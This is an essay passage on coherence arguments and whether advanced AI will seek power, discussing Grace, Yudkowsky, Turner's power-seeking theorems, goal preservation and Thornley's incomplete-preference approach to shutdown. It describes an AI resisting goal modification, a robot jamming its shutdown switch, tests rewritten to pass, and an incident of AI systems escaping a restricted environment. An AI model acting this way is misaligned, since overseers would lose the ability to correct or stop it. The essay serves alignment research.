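Her main example of the first route is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, and later takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 instead of $5 and can't go to the classes. An onlooker could say that the assistant wanted exactly this sequence of deals. But suppose it prefers a membership to none, a better membership to a worse one, and more money to less, and weighs these differently in each comparison. Then it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change.

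This requires preferences that are more than a summary of behaviour. Grace illustrates the difference with two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting there, and the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Both cars are standing still, but we expect the second one to drive off once the couple agrees. This difference is also about future behaviour, as a constructivist could point out, but we would predict that behaviour better by listening to the couples than by watching the cars.

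The second route can apply even if the AI's own preferences are consistent. Suppose you would never pay $13 for a red ball, but your AI pays $15 for one because it values red balls more on Tuesdays. The AI's behaviour is consistent, but as Grace points out, the two of you together could have done better, so you have a reason to change the AI.

Grace also suggests which way these changes will usually go. Suppose an agent will buy a red ball for fifteen blue ones and sell it for ten. If it starts with 60 blue balls and repeatedly buys and sells a red ball with the same person, after ten rounds it will have 10 blue balls left, too few to buy another red one. She expects such an agent to settle on a single exchange rate, perhaps twelve blue balls for a red one, because that is close to what it already does. It is much less likely to come to want the exact order of trades it made. With a single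 rate, the agent would also waste less and so have more effect on whatever it cares about. Similarly, two drivers who want to go to different places and keep swapping the wheel won't get far towards either.

Grace presents these as guesses, and they are plausible, but whether they are right depends on how an agent corrects itself. An agent with no definite exchange rate between red and blue balls could avoid these losses without adopting one, by remembering which trades it had turned down, as Thornley's agent does.

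She doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. People still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. But computers have quickly learned to do many things that took people that long, so human inconsistency is weak evidence about machines.

AI Impacts adds that the pressure towards goals applies only to systems that are already at least minimally goal-directed. An agent with no preferences at all has no conflicts to resolve, so its makers would have to supply the goals. One of Shah's readers suggested that even a small goal-directed part of an AI would tend to remove the AI's other habits. Shah thought this seemed right, but replied that proving it would require assumptions about the rest of the system.

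### Training that grades results

In a 2026 comment, Yudkowsky returned to Shah's essay and wrote that its objection fails. He argued that if developers score an AI on later outcomes, they will give low scores to strategies that go in circles. An AI could in principle prefer histories that contain circular trades, he wrote, but reinforcement learning would remove that preference. He said the same of animals, which mostly behave as if they ranked what they want.

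As evidence, he cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI systems hacked their way out of a restricted environment. He thought that systems with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to do this.

Another commenter replied that this was a good argument, but not the one Shah had criticised. To conclude that capable AI will seek power, we need a reason to think it will have preferences about outcomes, and an argument that capable agents with such preferences will seek power. Yudkowsky had supplied the first of these. Developers do train AI on results, especially when a program can check whether an answer is right, but no theorem about consistent choice implies that they will.

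Someone else objected that Shah's title was misleading because "coherence arguments" had always included arguments about training. Whatever we call Yudkowsky's argument, the evidence for it has to come from how people train AI and what that training produces.

The fruit trader example shows how training could have this effect. Suppose developers give an agent 10 points if it has an apple at the end, minus one for every penny it spends. It scores 10 if it refuses every trade, and 7 if it pays three pennies to trade in a circle back to the apple. Training will make the circle less likely each time the agent tries it. But an agent that always takes the left-hand corridor when both are equally short loses no points, so training does not discourage the habit.

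Developers can also grade how an agent gets its results. They might give a coding system 1 point for passing the tests and take away 2 if it rewrote them. The score then depends on what the system did as well as on the finished program. If their checks miss some ways of cheating, training will favour those instead. And if they score only what has happened by the end of a two-hour task, the scores don't reward an AI for caring about what happens next year. It may still come to care, depending on how it generalises from its training.

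The Hugging Face incident is evidence that AI systems can work towards a result in ways that nobody authorised, but it is much weaker evidence that they maximise a fixed utility function. An AI could break out of a restricted environment during one task without having consistent preferences about anything else or wanting the same things in its next task. Even so, the incident counts against the hope that AI trained on results will behave like the twitching robot.

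The commenter who answered Yudkowsky also expects powerful AI to care almost entirely about outcomes, for several reasons besides training, including competition between developers. But they thought it important that nobody has proved this, because the exceptions might help people build safer systems. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay pessimistic about aligning AI, lists "consequentialist preferences" among three points on which its author seems to disagree with Yudkowsky.

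The commenter illustrated the gap with a classroom of teenagers playing a stock market game. They don't care about ending the lesson with a lot of pretend money, and would rather push prices to funny numbers such as 69 and 666. Anyone who did want pretend money could find easy profits everywhere. Someone pointed out in reply that the students chasing funny numbers would soon run out of pretend money, so players who traded consistently would end up setting the prices.

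That is Grace's third route, and it works only if players who lose money also lose influence. If the teacher gave everyone more money before each lesson, players could keep their odd prices all year. AI systems are probably more like players who can run out of money, since developers tend to drop models that score badly. But developers and customers choose which models to keep using based on what they measure, which may include whether a model follows instructions as well as what it achieves.

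### Counting the goals that call for power

Now suppose an AI does care about future outcomes. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved in a simple model that if extra resources would let an agent achieve strictly higher utility, every optimal strategy uses them. In their example, an agent doesn't care what happens in one region of a model universe. If it can burn that region's resources to improve other regions, it will, even if people live there. This outcome depends on the agent's indifference. If burning the region would gain 5 units of utility elsewhere but the agent valued what was there at 8, it would leave the region alone.

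*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alex Turner and colleagues including Shah, instead asks how many reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. Suppose a robot sends two commands. The first either disconnects its motors permanently or leaves them connected. The second sends it to one of three rooms, but if the motors are disconnected, it stays in the dock. Three of the four possible final states require working motors.

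The values 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these states in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best state is one of the three rooms. A robot that cares only about where it ends up would keep its motors connected under three quarters of these utility functions. With 99 rooms, the share would be 99%. Turner and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for environments with suitable symmetries and agents that care enough about the distant future.

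The count depends on what we treat as an outcome. Suppose we assign values to complete histories, including the commands the robot sends. After disconnecting its motors, the robot can still send any of three second commands, although they have no effect. There are now six histories, three of them with the motors disconnected. Each of the six is equally likely to be the best, so the robot disconnects its motors for half of the utility functions. Turner has acknowledged that the tendency to seek power disappears for utility functions over histories of actions and observations. The result therefore can't replace the premise that the AI cares about states of the world.

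It also doesn't show which functions training will produce. If engineers trained the robot so that 95% of the time it valued the dock most, it would disconnect its motors 95% of the time, even though this is the best choice under only a quarter of all functions. In a discussion of Shah's essay, Turner agreed that one could object that developers don't choose reward functions at random, but he thought this didn't matter much because the theorems still reveal a lot about the pressures that optimisation creates. The theorems do show that an engineer who wants the robot to disconnect itself is aiming for an unusual function, but engineers do this all the time. For example, very few of the possible reward functions for a chess program reward winning at chess.

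In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney formalised the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals and found some truth in it. But he argued that the claim might not predict much, because we can't always say which option gives an agent more power without knowing the agent's goals. For example, whether a warehouse key or a laboratory key is more useful to someone depends on whether they want to store grain or test drugs. Having both keys gives more power than having either one alone, but many real choices are like choosing between the two.

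Tarsney thinks the claim that agents tend to seek power is more predictive for those with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This makes sense, because an agent that controlled everything would not have to choose one kind of power over another. The prediction is therefore strongest for the systems that people worry about most, and weaker for an AI office assistant choosing between two tools.

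Chess programs play far better than any person, yet one of Shah's readers pointed out that nobody has seen one shut down other programs to get more computing power. An ordinary chess program searches only through chess moves, and shutting down other programs isn't one of them. Another reader described how a program that learns from its own games might do it anyway. If its search used up the computer's memory, the operating system might close other programs to free some. The chess program could then search further and win more often, so training would reinforce its heavy use of memory. It would have learned to take resources from other programs without having any information about them. This is only a thought experiment, but it shows why predicting what a program will do requires knowing about its training process and the computer it runs on, as well as its goal.

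### Would the goal stay the same?

The argument also assumes that the utility function stays fixed. As Ngo pointed out in 2019, no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. In his example, a traveller who starts in San Francisco might prefer San Jose in the morning, Berkeley at noon and San Francisco in the evening. She would pay $150 to end up where she started, even though she did what she preferred at every moment.

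But if she cares in the morning about how much money she'll have at night, and knows how her tastes will change, she has a reason to stop herself. The same reasoning applies to machines. Suppose an AI values apples, and its engineers plan to make it value bananas tomorrow. It expects to produce 100 apples by the end of the year if it stops them, and 100 bananas but no apples if it doesn't. By its current utility function, stopping them is worth 100 and letting them go ahead is worth 0. For this reason, Omohundro argued that AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

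The calculation works only if the AI's current function ranks what happens after the change. If the AI cares only about how many apples there are this evening, it has no reason to care what it will value tomorrow. It must also be able to stop the engineers without losing more apples than it saves.

The AI must also use its current function to evaluate the change. If it used the function it would have afterwards, it would favour a new function that assigned 1,000 points to sitting idle. Researchers call this problem wireheading, and Shah's essay cites Daniel Dewey's argument that using the current function avoids it. But an AI that uses its current function has a reason to stop its engineers from correcting its goals.

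All of this assumes that the AI starts with one utility function, and current systems may not. Trhlik and colleagues found that the trade-offs language models make depend on the kind of text they are writing. A utility function that counted the kind of text as part of each outcome could still fit all these trade-offs, but it wouldn't support the argument about resistance. Suppose an assistant wants to finish a report when it is writing one and to fix a program when it is coding. While writing, it may have a reason to prevent interruptions, but it has no reason to gather resources for next week's coding, because it doesn't currently care about coding.

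Training can also give a system a different goal from the one it rewards. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to play well without learning to pursue the coin. Turner argued more generally in 2022 that we shouldn't assume a trained system will try to get reward, because reward strengthens its habits during training and need not become its goal.

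A fixed goal that nobody intended would still be a concern, since the system may need resources to pursue it. There is less reason for concern if training leaves a collection of habits that don't serve a single goal. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues that no human or other animal is strongly coherent, and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce agents that are. The evidence about people is good, but the claim about deep learning is a prediction, and Yudkowsky's argument is a reason to doubt it. Training on longer tasks gives developers more opportunities to penalise habits that work against each other. To find out how coherent this makes a system, we would have to give it different tasks and check whether it pursued the same goal in all of them.

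### Incomplete preferences and shutdown

If coherence isn't inevitable, designers might make use of that. *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for a utility function that would make an agent useful but also willing to be switched off, and didn't find a satisfactory one. Thornley thinks this was because the paper considered only agents with complete preferences. He proposes training agents to have preferential gaps between being switched off earlier and later.

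Consider a robot that collects coins. There is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off at noon. Otherwise it will run until evening. It can spend some time jamming the switch, which costs it one coin but lowers the chance of a noon shutdown to 10%.

| What the robot does | Coins if it stops at noon | Coins if it stops in the evening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 3 | 8 | 5.5 |
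| Jams the switch | 2 | 7 | 6.5 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of coins will jam the switch. Thornley's agent compares coins only between runs of the same length. Jamming the switch would get it fewer coins whether it stops at noon or in the evening, so it leaves the switch alone.

We could try to get the same result from a utility function by adding 5 to the utility of every run that ends at noon. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth 8 on average and jamming it would be worth 7. But suppose the robot gets better at its job and could collect 12 coins by the evening, or 11 if it jammed the switch. Leaving the switch alone would now be worth ½ × 8 + ½ × 12 = 10, and jamming it would be worth 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 11 = 10.6, so the robot would jam the switch. The engineers would have to adjust the bonus every time the robot's prospects changed. With a preferential gap they wouldn't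 have to, because jamming the switch would still mean fewer coins whether the run ended at noon (2 instead of 3) or in the evening (11 instead of 12).

Even with the gap, the robot would have no preference against jamming the switch if it could do so without giving anything up. If the best tool for collecting coins also blocked the switch, the robot would use it, because it would get more coins no matter when it stopped. Thornley warns that an agent can be dangerous without being an expected utility maximiser, and accepts that agents trained in the standard way may still turn out to be expected utility maximisers.

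Someone would therefore have to train an agent to have these gaps in its preferences. Thornley and colleagues have tried this in an early test with very simple agents in small grid worlds. They gave an agent less reward when it kept choosing runs of the same length, which encouraged it to vary when it stopped while still collecting as much as it could in each run. A more capable system would also face the pressure that Wentworth and Lorell described, because it could sometimes do better by filling in its gaps. Ordinary training on results might also lead it to fill them in, since an agent that keeps running usually gets more done.
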